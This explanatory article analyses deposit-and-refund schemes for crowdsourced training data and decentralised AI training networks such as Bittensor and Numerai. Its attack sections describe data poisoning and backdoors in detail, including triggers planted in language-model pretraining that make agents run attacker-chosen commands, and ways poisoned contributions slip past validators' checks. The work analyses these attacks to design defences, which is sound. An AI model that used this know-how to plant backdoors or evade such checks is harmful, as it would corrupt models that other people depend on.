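A deposit scheme penalizes only what its check detects. A contributor of poisoned data gets the deposit back if the data has changed the check's result by the time the refund is due, or if the damage falls outside what the check covers. Honest contributors can lose deposits on correct but unusual data, because the check may be unable to distinguish it from an attack.

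### Capturing the model that judges

In deposit, refund and take, the model that an attacker wants to damage also decides whether the attacker gets a refund. Imagine a model that groups similar examples into small regions and predicts, for each region, the label that most of its examples have. One region contains eight examples, all with the correct label. An attacker adds twelve with the wrong label. The outcome depends on how many correct labels other people add before the refunds are due:

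| New correct labels | Correct against wrong | Model's prediction | Attacker's 12 deposits | Honest deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 against 12 | Wrong | All refunded | All 3 forfeited |
| 5 | 13 against 12 | Correct | All forfeited | All 5 refunded |

Two more honest labels reverse every payment. In the first case, the attacker also has twelve refunds added to his record, so he can report the three correct labels and take a share of their deposits. Harris's simulated bad agent did this when it corrupted the model.

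The attacker needs the majority only when claiming the refunds. If two more correct labels arrive the next day, the model will be right again, but the contract will already have paid.

Honest contributors may also hesitate to correct the region. The first person to add a correct label after the attack needs four others to do the same, and loses the deposit if only two do. Anyone who doubts that enough others will follow is better off not contributing, which makes the capture more likely to succeed.

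A deposit that rises with the frequency of updates limits this attack to people with enough cash. Under the deposit rule in the earlier example, twelve evenly spaced labels in an hour require $1,200 in deposits, but the attacker gets all of it back if the attack works. The attack then costs less than $10, including about $8.64 in fees at Harris's 2020 prices and a week's interest on the deposits.

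The attacker is therefore betting the $1,200 on having the majority. Ignoring fees, an attacker who is 90% sure of winning needs the damage to be worth only about $133 to break even. If enough honest people are watching to make the odds even, the damage has to be worth $1,200.

The attacker can also reduce the stake by submitting labels slowly. Twelve labels, one every two hours, require only about $50 in total deposits if nobody else updates the model. The slower pace gives other people more time to respond, but few of them may be watching a region with only eight examples. Attacking a perceptron takes even less effort because a single label can change its predictions, as its sudden drops in accuracy on the fitness data suggested.

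### Longer waits and limits on similar data

If honest contributors add one correct label to the region every two days, three arrive within a seven-day waiting time and the attacker keeps its deposits. Extending the waiting time to eleven days allows five to arrive, and the attacker then forfeits all its deposits.

But an attacker who expected five could submit fourteen wrong labels instead of twelve and win by 14 to 13. The longer wait would lock up every honest contributor's money for four more days, while the attacker would need only two more labels. Longer waits help most where honest data arrives quickly, and hardly at all for rare cases that few people submit.

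The limit on similar data that Harris and Waggoner suggest can also backfire. If a limit of five new examples per region per week applies to everyone together, it would stop twelve wrong labels from arriving at once, but the attacker can fill all five places each week and leave none for corrections. After two weeks, the region would have ten wrong labels and eight correct ones. If each account has its own limit, the attacker can submit all twelve at once from three accounts.

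### Triggers that ordinary tests miss

A hidden trigger lets an attacker control the model's predictions on inputs that almost never appear in honest contributors' data. The model behaves normally on that data, so it can meet any pass mark on a test set that doesn't contain the trigger.

When a contract uses the model to judge contributions, an attacker whose trigger works also gets deposits back, because the model has learned to give the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present. If Khan and Abusaqer's white square worked as well on the poisoned training pictures as it did in their tests, a contract using their model would refund about 97% of the attacker's deposits.

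A person looking at those pictures could still see that the labels were wrong. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this dirty-label poisoning and distinguishes it from clean-label poisoning, in which human annotators would accept the label on every poisoned example. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the example so that the model learns to associate a trigger with that label.

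According to *HalluProbe* (2026), clean-label triggers are generally weaker than dirty-label ones but harder to detect, and defences that look for inconsistent labels work less well against them. However, in *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) created a clean-label trigger that worked 95.72% of the time. They poisoned 20 correctly labelled images, or 0.04% of the training data, in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. On a larger dataset, poisoning 0.4% of the images gave a success rate above 83% without reducing accuracy on normal images.

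With a deposit of $50 per image, the 20 poisoned images would lock up $1,000. A judge that checks only whether the label is right would return all of it, except any deposits it took by mistake. It would do the same with a larger deposit.

### The 250-document experiment

The number of poisoned items matters because most schemes charge a deposit for each item contributed. The largest test so far is the 250-document study mentioned earlier, which Davies and Gal ran in 2025 with colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of four sizes, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

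They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. The researchers taught existing models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed, and the models' general abilities hardly changed.

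The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, the largest model was small by current standards, and the researchers didn't test whether triggers planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic later stages. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a trigger. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

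### What the 2026 follow-ups found

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour through all the later stages of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running computer commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

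For each test prompt, the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the command. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The poisoned models' average scores on standard tests were within one percentage point of the clean models' averages.

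This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish one. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the less effective trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, and that figure comes from a single training run. The main experiments used 200 times as much poison, or roughly 500,000 documents. The 250-document result therefore can't be generalised to every behaviour an attacker might want to plant.

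In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied the poisoning of training sets through comments on public web pages. They simulated the collection and filtering of web text and estimated that about 0.13% of attempted insertions would survive. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data.

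The filters can't distinguish poisoned comments from honest ones. Among pages whose comments survived text extraction, they discarded about 94% of those with poisoned comments and 93% of those with ordinary ones. A scheme that used these filters to decide who loses a deposit would take deposits from nearly all honest commenters.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the poison raised the preference for that company by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after clean fine-tuning. In the largest, with 1.3 billion, the effect fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. Hu and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size, perhaps because ordinary fine-tuning data changes how a model answers general questions but rarely contains an attacker's trigger.

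### Poison that looks harmless by itself

A judge might test each contribution by training a model on it and looking for damage. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how this can fail. They added a small white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. A classifier trained on this data mistook only 9.8% of patched test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7.

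The researchers then added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4. The error rate on the patched pictures rose to 60.5%, while the model almost never made the same mistake on pictures without the patch. According to the researchers, the clean pictures teach the model to associate the label "7" with the patch rather than with some other feature of the poisoned pictures.

A person could spot those wrong labels, but another experiment used poison with no visible fault. A language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing German words. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, the second model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained a particular name.

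In a deposit scheme, the honest contributors would have supplied the data that activated the trigger. If they did so after the attacker got the deposit back, even a perfect test of the model at refund time would have found little wrong. A scheme that charges each contributor for the change in test loss could also charge the honest contributors instead of the attacker if its test set contained the trigger.

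The attack still needs a minimum amount of poisoned data. With 100,000 clean lists, it took about 500 poisoned ones to attack one of the models that Clarke and colleagues tested. Deposits could therefore exclude an attacker who doesn't have enough money to cover all the deposits at once.

### The problem with charging for each item

Suppose a scheme requires a $50 deposit per document and an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents. The attacker has to lock up $12,500, whether the honest dataset contains 10,000 documents or 10 million. Honest contributors would have to lock up $500,000 for the smaller dataset and $500 million for the larger one, if all their deposits were outstanding at once. To make the attacker lock up $1 million, the scheme would have to require a deposit of $4,000 per document from everyone.

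Deposits work better against general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with different amounts of random poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality roughly followed a power law:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (share of poisoned data)^a

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The numbers C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, so an attacker has to submit more poisoned data, and put down a larger total deposit, as the honest dataset grows.

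The scheme also has to define carefully what counts as one item. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one web page into the training data could make that page longer. A deposit should therefore depend on the amount of text, not just the number of files.

### Attackers who build a good record first

Attackers can exploit deposits that shrink with good conduct by submitting harmless data first. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns of the same weakness in reputation systems for federated learning. One of the simulated workers in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (2019) performs well on six tasks to raise its reputation, then uses poisoned or unreliable data 80% of the time.

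An attacker can also mix good and bad contributions. *FLARE* (2025) simulates participants who are honest 70% of the time and attack the other 30%. Suppose a participant's record gains one point for each accepted contribution and loses one for each rejected contribution. Such a participant would gain an average of 0.4 points per contribution, even if the judge caught every attack and accepted all honest data.

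A common reply is to make reputation quick to lose and slow to regain. In the simulations in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021), participants who turned bad lost reputation quickly, while those who turned good took a long time to regain it. This works if the judge catches most of the poison; otherwise, the attacker may have a better record than some honest participants.

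Suppose the judge rejects 20% of poisoned contributions, 5% of ordinary honest ones and 10% of honest ones with unusual data. An attacker who submits ordinary honest data 70% of the time and poisoned data the rest of the time will have 9.5% of contributions rejected. An honest contributor with unusual data will have 10% rejected, and so will fare slightly worse than the attacker under any rule based only on the number of rejections.

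*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) compares several systems in which malicious participants' reputations were supposed to fall towards zero. When the honest participants' data varied, one system left attackers who planted stealthy triggers with reputations of up to about 0.85. Other systems separated honest from malicious participants much better, so this failure depends partly on how a system judges contributions.

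If everyone pays the same deposit, an attacker gains nothing by building a good record before attacking, because the hundredth contribution puts as much money at risk as the first. But honest regular contributors don't get a lower deposit either, however many good contributions they have made.

### Honest data that looks like an attack

Suppose the correct answer has changed in the region with eight old labels. Twelve contributors submit the new answer, while three who haven't noticed the change submit the old one, bringing its total to 11. The new answer wins by one, and the contract refunds everyone who submitted it.

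A real change in the correct answer can produce the same sequence of events as the successful attack. In both cases, the contract receives twelve labels that contradict the existing ones and three that agree with the twelve. If five people submit the old answer instead, the twelve who were right lose their deposits. A rule that uses only the labels can't prevent the attack without also preventing the model from learning about the change. The contract would need other evidence, such as a trusted source or a record of who the contributors are.

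Ambiguous data causes a similar problem even when nothing changes. Suppose 60% of people consider a certain kind of review positive and 40% consider it negative. If the model follows the majority, the 40% will lose their deposits, although their answers are reasonable. They may then stop contributing or start submitting "positive", and the dataset would eventually show no sign of the disagreement. Harris and Waggoner advise contributors to stick to unambiguous data, which protects their deposits but leaves the model with fewer examples of difficult cases.

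Rare groups face this risk all the time. If a speech model has learned mainly from one accent, correct transcripts of another may look like errors. Robust aggregation, which limits the influence of extreme examples or updates, can increase the risk. Halder and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which rare examples carry useful information. A low limit discards much of that information, but raising it gives poison more influence. The best limit rises as the share of poison falls, but a designer usually doesn't know that share.

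These risks add to the temptation to submit only what the model already predicts. In the toy region, someone who copies the captured model's wrong label increases that label's lead from 12–11 to 13–11. That person may only want a safe refund and a better record, not to damage the model. The same behaviour makes correct regions harder to update when the right answer changes. If contributors increase the number of old labels from eight to 50, a new answer needs 51 labels to replace the old one.

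### Going back to an earlier model

Harris and Waggoner explain that users can restore an earlier version of a corrupted model by running a copy of the blockchain only up to the point where the model still worked well. Harris suggests choosing that point with a hidden test set and starting a new version from there. But a trigger may not affect the test score, so users might not know that they need to go back, or how far.

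Going back also discards the honest data that arrived later. Harris proposes retraining the model on data that the scheme identified as good, but after a capture the contract's record is wrong. In the first case in the toy region, it lists the attacker's twelve labels as good and the three new honest ones as bad, so retraining on the data that earned refunds would restore the poison and leave out the corrections. Somebody has to check the data independently, or use only data that earned refunds before the attack. Harris and Waggoner suggest cleaning a dataset with methods such as clustering, which groups similar data, before training a new model on it.

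*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a federated learning system in which the server returns to an earlier version of the model if its error rises by more than a set factor in one round. The server also reduces the reputation of everyone who took part in that round. Honest participants who shared the round with an attacker lose reputation too, but regain it through successful rounds. For example, if a bad round halves a participant's reputation and each successful round raises it by 10%, the participant needs eight successful rounds to recover.

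Restoring an earlier model doesn't reverse payments, so the attacker in the toy region keeps his refunds and the three honest contributors don't get their lost deposits back. A sponsor could compensate them from a reserve, but would first have to establish which contributions were honest, since attackers could otherwise claim compensation too.

If users move to a new contract with the earlier model, the old contract still holds any pending deposits and will use the corrupted model to decide whether to refund them. A contract's designer could include a way to freeze payments during a dispute, and a longer waiting time would leave more money to freeze. But somebody would need the power to start and end the freeze, and an attacker who gained that power could delay honest contributors' refunds.

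## What have networks that use real money shown?

Open networks have trained language models with up to 72 billion parameters by paying contributors for useful work, but they didn't take refundable deposits. The hedge fund Numerai does take deposits, and it destroys some or all of a participant's deposit when their predictions score badly. But Numerai collects predictions rather than training data, so deposits on shared training data remain largely untested outside simulations.

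### Deposits, entry fees and withheld rewards

Most of the evidence from live networks comes from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own currency, TAO. It consists of separate projects called subnets, each with its own task and scoring rules. Contributors are called miners, and those who check their work are called validators.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), describes Gauntlet, a Bittensor mechanism that scores model updates and pays for them. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, by Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), describes a project that pays each miner to run part of one large model. Numerai's own guide, *Staking*, gives the rules for its deposits.

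| System | What people contribute | Money they put up | Cost of bad work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerai | Predictions about shares | Refundable deposit (optional) | Some or all of the deposit |
| Gauntlet | Model updates | Bittensor's registration fee, not refunded | Lower pay or none |
| IOTA | Computation | Bittensor's registration fee, not refunded | Lower pay or none |
| Deposit, refund and take | Labeled examples | Refundable deposit | The deposit, but only in simulations and demonstrations |

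Microsoft doesn't appear to have run deposit, refund and take publicly with real deposits.

A registration fee makes it more expensive to open many accounts. But miners don't get the fee back even if they behave well, so once they have paid it, only the prospect of future pay gives them a reason to be honest.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

In each round, miners start from the same model, train it on their own machines and publish their updates before a deadline. A validator then tries out some of the updates one at a time:

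score = L(model) − L(model after a small step along the update)

L is the loss on a random sample of the training data. If an update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.496, it scores 0.004. If it raises the loss to 2.510, it scores −0.010. Unlike in the bounty scheme, every update in a round starts from the same model, so a miner's score doesn't depend on who submitted earlier in the round.

The validator takes a smaller step than the one used in training, because a large step along a single miner's update can raise the loss even when the update is good.

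Scores vary a lot from round to round, and in the first large run the validators could test only five miners per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the tested miners against one another and updates a running rating for each, similar to a chess rating. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a miner that trained on twice as much data soon had a higher rating than a normal one, and a miner whose model was three steps out of date saw its rating fall.

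### Copied and oversized updates

Miners can read one another's updates, so a lazy miner could copy a good one and submit it before the deadline. Someone could also register twice and submit the same update from both accounts.

To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each miner some data to train on. The validator checks whether the update lowers the loss more on the assigned data than on random data, and keeps a running average μ of the results:

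new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × result

The result is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned data and −1 if it helps more on the random data. γ determines how slowly the average changes. If γ is 0.9, a new miner who passes ten tests in a row raises μ from 0 to about 0.65. A miner who copies updates should pass about as often as they fail, so their μ stays close to 0. Gauntlet multiplies the rating by μ, so copying even an excellent update earns a low overall score.

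Gauntlet also multiplies μ by 0.75 each time a miner misses the deadline, uses the wrong format or falls too far behind the shared model. Five such failures in a row cut μ by about 76%.

The test for duplicates seems to miss some cases where one person uses two accounts to submit nearly the same update. If that person trains one model on both accounts' assigned data, the update should help more on each assigned set than on random data, so both accounts could pass. Gauntlet also discourages extra accounts by squaring each miner's lead over the lowest scorer before it divides the rewards. A miner with twice the lead earns four times as much, so it usually pays to combine ten machines in one account. But squaring doesn't discourage extra accounts if each one can submit the combined result.

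Finally, Gauntlet limits how much one miner can change the model. In the first run, it scaled the updates of the 15 highest-scoring miners to the same size before combining them. Without scaling, an update a thousand times larger than the others would determine almost the whole result. Lidin and colleagues report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious miners, but give no figures.

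### Two models trained by open groups

The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The researchers also trained a model of the same size conventionally for the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. On two other tests, the network's model scored 71.4% against the conventional model's 71.9%, and 59.2% against 58.9%.

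Open training may still have been less efficient. The conventional model trained on 120 billion tokens, while the miners used somewhere between 100 and 200 billion. The researchers couldn't measure the exact amount because miners were free to use more data than the standard program did. In the first half of the run, the open model learned faster than the conventional one, which suggests the rewards encouraged miners to do extra work.

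The second run was much larger. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 different accounts contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 were active at a time, and Gauntlet used updates from 16.9 of them (the limit was 20).

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion parameters) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
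| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as the two comparison models, which were trained in ordinary data centres, although LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and was far from the best available by 2026. Differences in training data also make it hard to tell how much the open network helped or hurt.

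### Attacks that may never have happened

Neither report counts attempted attacks. The Covenant-72B report mentions that Gauntlet excluded some miners on suspicion of copying, but doesn't give a number. About 31% of active miners went unused in an average round, but that figure doesn't measure cheating, because the organisers kept spare miners available to replace any that dropped out, and some updates were of low quality.

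The good results could therefore mean that Gauntlet stopped attackers, that the rewards deterred them or that nobody made a serious attempt. Cost may have kept some people away. Each Covenant-72B miner was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which cost far more to run than the ordinary computer needed to mislabel film reviews.

A careful attacker could probably have passed the tests. Gauntlet measures loss on random training data, which would hardly ever contain an attacker's trigger. A miner could train on the assigned data plus some poisoned examples and still submit an update that lowered the loss. Neither report describes a search for hidden behaviour in the finished model.

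Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected and that one very bad update could get through before a miner's score falls. With five tests per round and at least 15 active miners, a randomly chosen miner has at most a one in three chance of being tested in a given round.

The threat of lower pay also weakens as training nears its end. If a miner makes a profit of $50 per round, losing all future pay costs the miner $5,000 when 100 rounds remain, but only $50 when one remains. A deposit returned only after an inspection of the finished model would keep its full value as a threat through the last round.

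These runs also had an easier problem than a project that collects new data. The organisers supplied the training text and the miners supplied computing power, so validators could judge the updates on samples of that text, much like using a trusted test set. A project that asks strangers for new film reviews may have no trusted data to judge contributions against.

### Why IOTA stopped paying only the winner

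Miners on the subnet that now runs IOTA used to each train a complete model, and the rewards went to whoever had the best one. They produced models with up to 14 billion parameters this way. But Quinque and colleagues report that the rule encouraged "model hoarding", since a miner who shared a good model would help a rival win. Teams competing for the Netflix Prize had the same reason to keep their methods secret.

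IOTA instead splits one model into groups of layers and gives each miner one group. Data passes through the miners in sequence, and IOTA pays each miner according to how many batches it has processed. The payments count for a fixed period and then expire, so a miner has to keep working to keep earning.

To check the work, a validator secretly picks a miner, repeats part of its calculations and compares the results. This requires miners to follow the prescribed method exactly, so they can't earn more by finding a better one, as they can under Gauntlet. The check can also confirm only that the miner did the calculation correctly, not that the original data was good.

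Quinque and colleagues propose a second check called CLASP. It sends data through randomly chosen combinations of miners and looks for miners whose presence is associated with a higher loss. In a toy simulation with five miners in each of five layers, the malicious ones stood out clearly. But the researchers assumed that a malicious miner would raise the loss by 10%. If an attacker raised it by only 1%, CLASP would need about 100 times as many samples to detect the attacker with the same confidence. CLASP wasn't part of the first release, and the researchers describe all their results as preliminary.

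### Who earns the rewards on Bittensor

Data from the wider network is less encouraging about how well rewards follow quality. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed about 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 accounts on 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. They work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company.

During that period, miners received 41% of new tokens, validators and their backers another 41%, and the subnet's creator 18%. Validators scored the miners, and Bittensor capped each miner's scores at the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded. If three validators hold 30%, 30% and 40% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, Bittensor counts the 0.9 as 0.5. This stops a minority from inflating a miner's pay, but anyone with most of the stake can decide what every miner earns.

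Lui and Sun calculated how closely stake, performance and rewards were correlated within each subnet, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward | Stake and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 | About 0 |

Researchers have concluded that Bittensor rewards wealth much more than quality. This is largely by design for validators, because the payment formula multiplies their scores by their stake. The result for miners is more surprising, since the formula for a miner's pay includes the validators' stakes but not the miner's own. Successful miners may leave their earnings staked, in which case high rewards would lead to high stakes rather than the reverse.

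The measure of performance is also weak. A miner's "trust" score comes from the validators, and a validator's score measures agreement with other validators. If most validators misjudged a miner, their mistake would count as good performance.

Stake was highly concentrated. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake, and in more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts could form a majority. These figures include many miners, who don't need a large stake to work. Among validators alone, the richest 1% still held about 66% in the median subnet.

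Lui and Sun tested several remedies by recalculating past payments. A small bonus for trusted miners barely changed the correlations of reward with performance and stake. Basing miners' rank entirely on trust raised the correlation with performance by about 0.36 but reduced the correlation with stake to about 0.05. They consider the weaker link to stake a drawback because it removes the incentive to stake.

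To prevent a takeover, they recommend capping the stake that counts for each account at the 88th percentile. In the historical data, this raised the share of accounts needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But the calculation assumes that rich participants wouldn't respond by splitting their stakes. With a cap of 100 tokens, someone with 1,000 tokens in one account would have a voting weight of 100, but could get the full 1,000 back by dividing the tokens among ten accounts. A participant in the forum discussion *Numerai Fireside Chat Aftermath* makes the same objection to stake limits and logarithmic weights.

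The records end just before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets, so the figures may not describe the network today. They also can't show whether validators fear losing their stakes. Lidin and colleagues describe the stakes as at risk, but the penalty in Lui and Sun's formulas reduces a validator's earnings, not the stake itself.

### Deposits on predictions at Numerai

Numerai trades on a combination of predictions from people who take part in its tournament. They can lock up the company's token, NMR, behind their predictions. After about 60 days of scoring, Numerai returns the deposit with a gain or a loss. For rounds since 6 November 2026, the rule is:

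return = 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC, limited to between −100% and +200%

NCORR measures how well the predictions match later results, and NMMC measures how much they add to the combined model. A participant who stakes 10 NMR and scores 0.01 and 0.005 earns 24% and gets back 12.4 NMR. If the scores are -0.01 and -0.005, the participant gets back 7.6 NMR.

Numerai destroys lost deposits, which is why it pays in NMR tokens rather than dollars. Because a lost deposit is destroyed, an attacker can't recover it through a second account. Numerai also doesn't need to pay checkers, because later results determine the scores.

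Predictions submitted without a deposit are scored but don't influence the combined model. The influence of other predictions depends on the size of their deposits, so someone who wants a tenth of the influence has to provide a tenth of the total deposits. But with shared training data, the deposits needed to plant a backdoor may stay the same no matter how much honest contributors deposit. Poisoned data can also affect a model long after the deposit is settled, while a bad prediction affects only its own round.

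The best evidence that deposits changed people's behaviour is one participant's recollection. In the forum thread *How was the tournament at the beginning of numerai?*, a participant who joined in 2016 describes people uploading thousands of random predictions before Numerai started destroying deposits. At that time, each entry was free and could win a prize. But Numerai also changed the currency it paid in around then, and the account includes no counts from before and after.

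Deposits alone don't make random predictions lose money on average, because gains and losses from luck tend to cancel out. Numerai plans to add a rule, starting with the round of 14 November 2026, that reduces winnings when a participant's predictions change a lot between rounds. A participant who submits completely new predictions will keep only about 0.02% of any winnings but still bear all losses. This should make it unprofitable to submit new random guesses each round, though someone could avoid the penalty by making bad predictions that stay similar from round to round.

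Participants have also exploited the payment rules without trying to predict anything. Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes linked accounts that staked on nearly opposite predictions. Their gains and losses mostly cancelled out, but a bonus paid more for success than it took away for failure. Numerai decided to cancel the payouts and ban three accounts, but it returned their original deposits of 120 NMR.

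The limits introduced in November 2026 could create a similar opportunity. Suppose two accounts stake 10 NMR each on opposite predictions, and one scores +150% while the other scores −150%. The first gains 15 NMR and the second loses only its stake of 10, for a combined profit of 5 NMR. Under the previous limits of 100% in both directions, they would have broken even. Such extreme scores may be rare, but in other rounds the two accounts together lose nothing except the use of their money.

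### Deposits in a currency whose price changes

Bittensor and Numerai both pay in their own tokens, so the value of a reward or penalty depends on the token's market price. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Bittensor's token, TAO, fell by 15% before partly recovering to $294. Covenant AI accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of the network and punishing the company. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied he could suspend a subnet's payments.

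A fall of that size could make a well-chosen deposit too small. In the earlier example with 20% detection and 2% false rejections, the deposit had to be between 200 and 260. Suppose those amounts are in dollars and a scheme requires a deposit of 0.75 tokens when a token costs $300. The deposit is worth $225, which is within the range. If the token's price falls by 15%, the deposit is worth about $191, and poisoning becomes profitable. If the price rises above about $347, honest contributors have reason to stay away.

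The scheme could adjust the number of tokens required for each new deposit, but that wouldn't change the value of deposits already locked up. The longer the waiting time, the more the price can move before anyone gets their money back. An attacker who expects the damage to lower the token's price could also bet against the token in advance and gain more from the fall than the deposit is worth.
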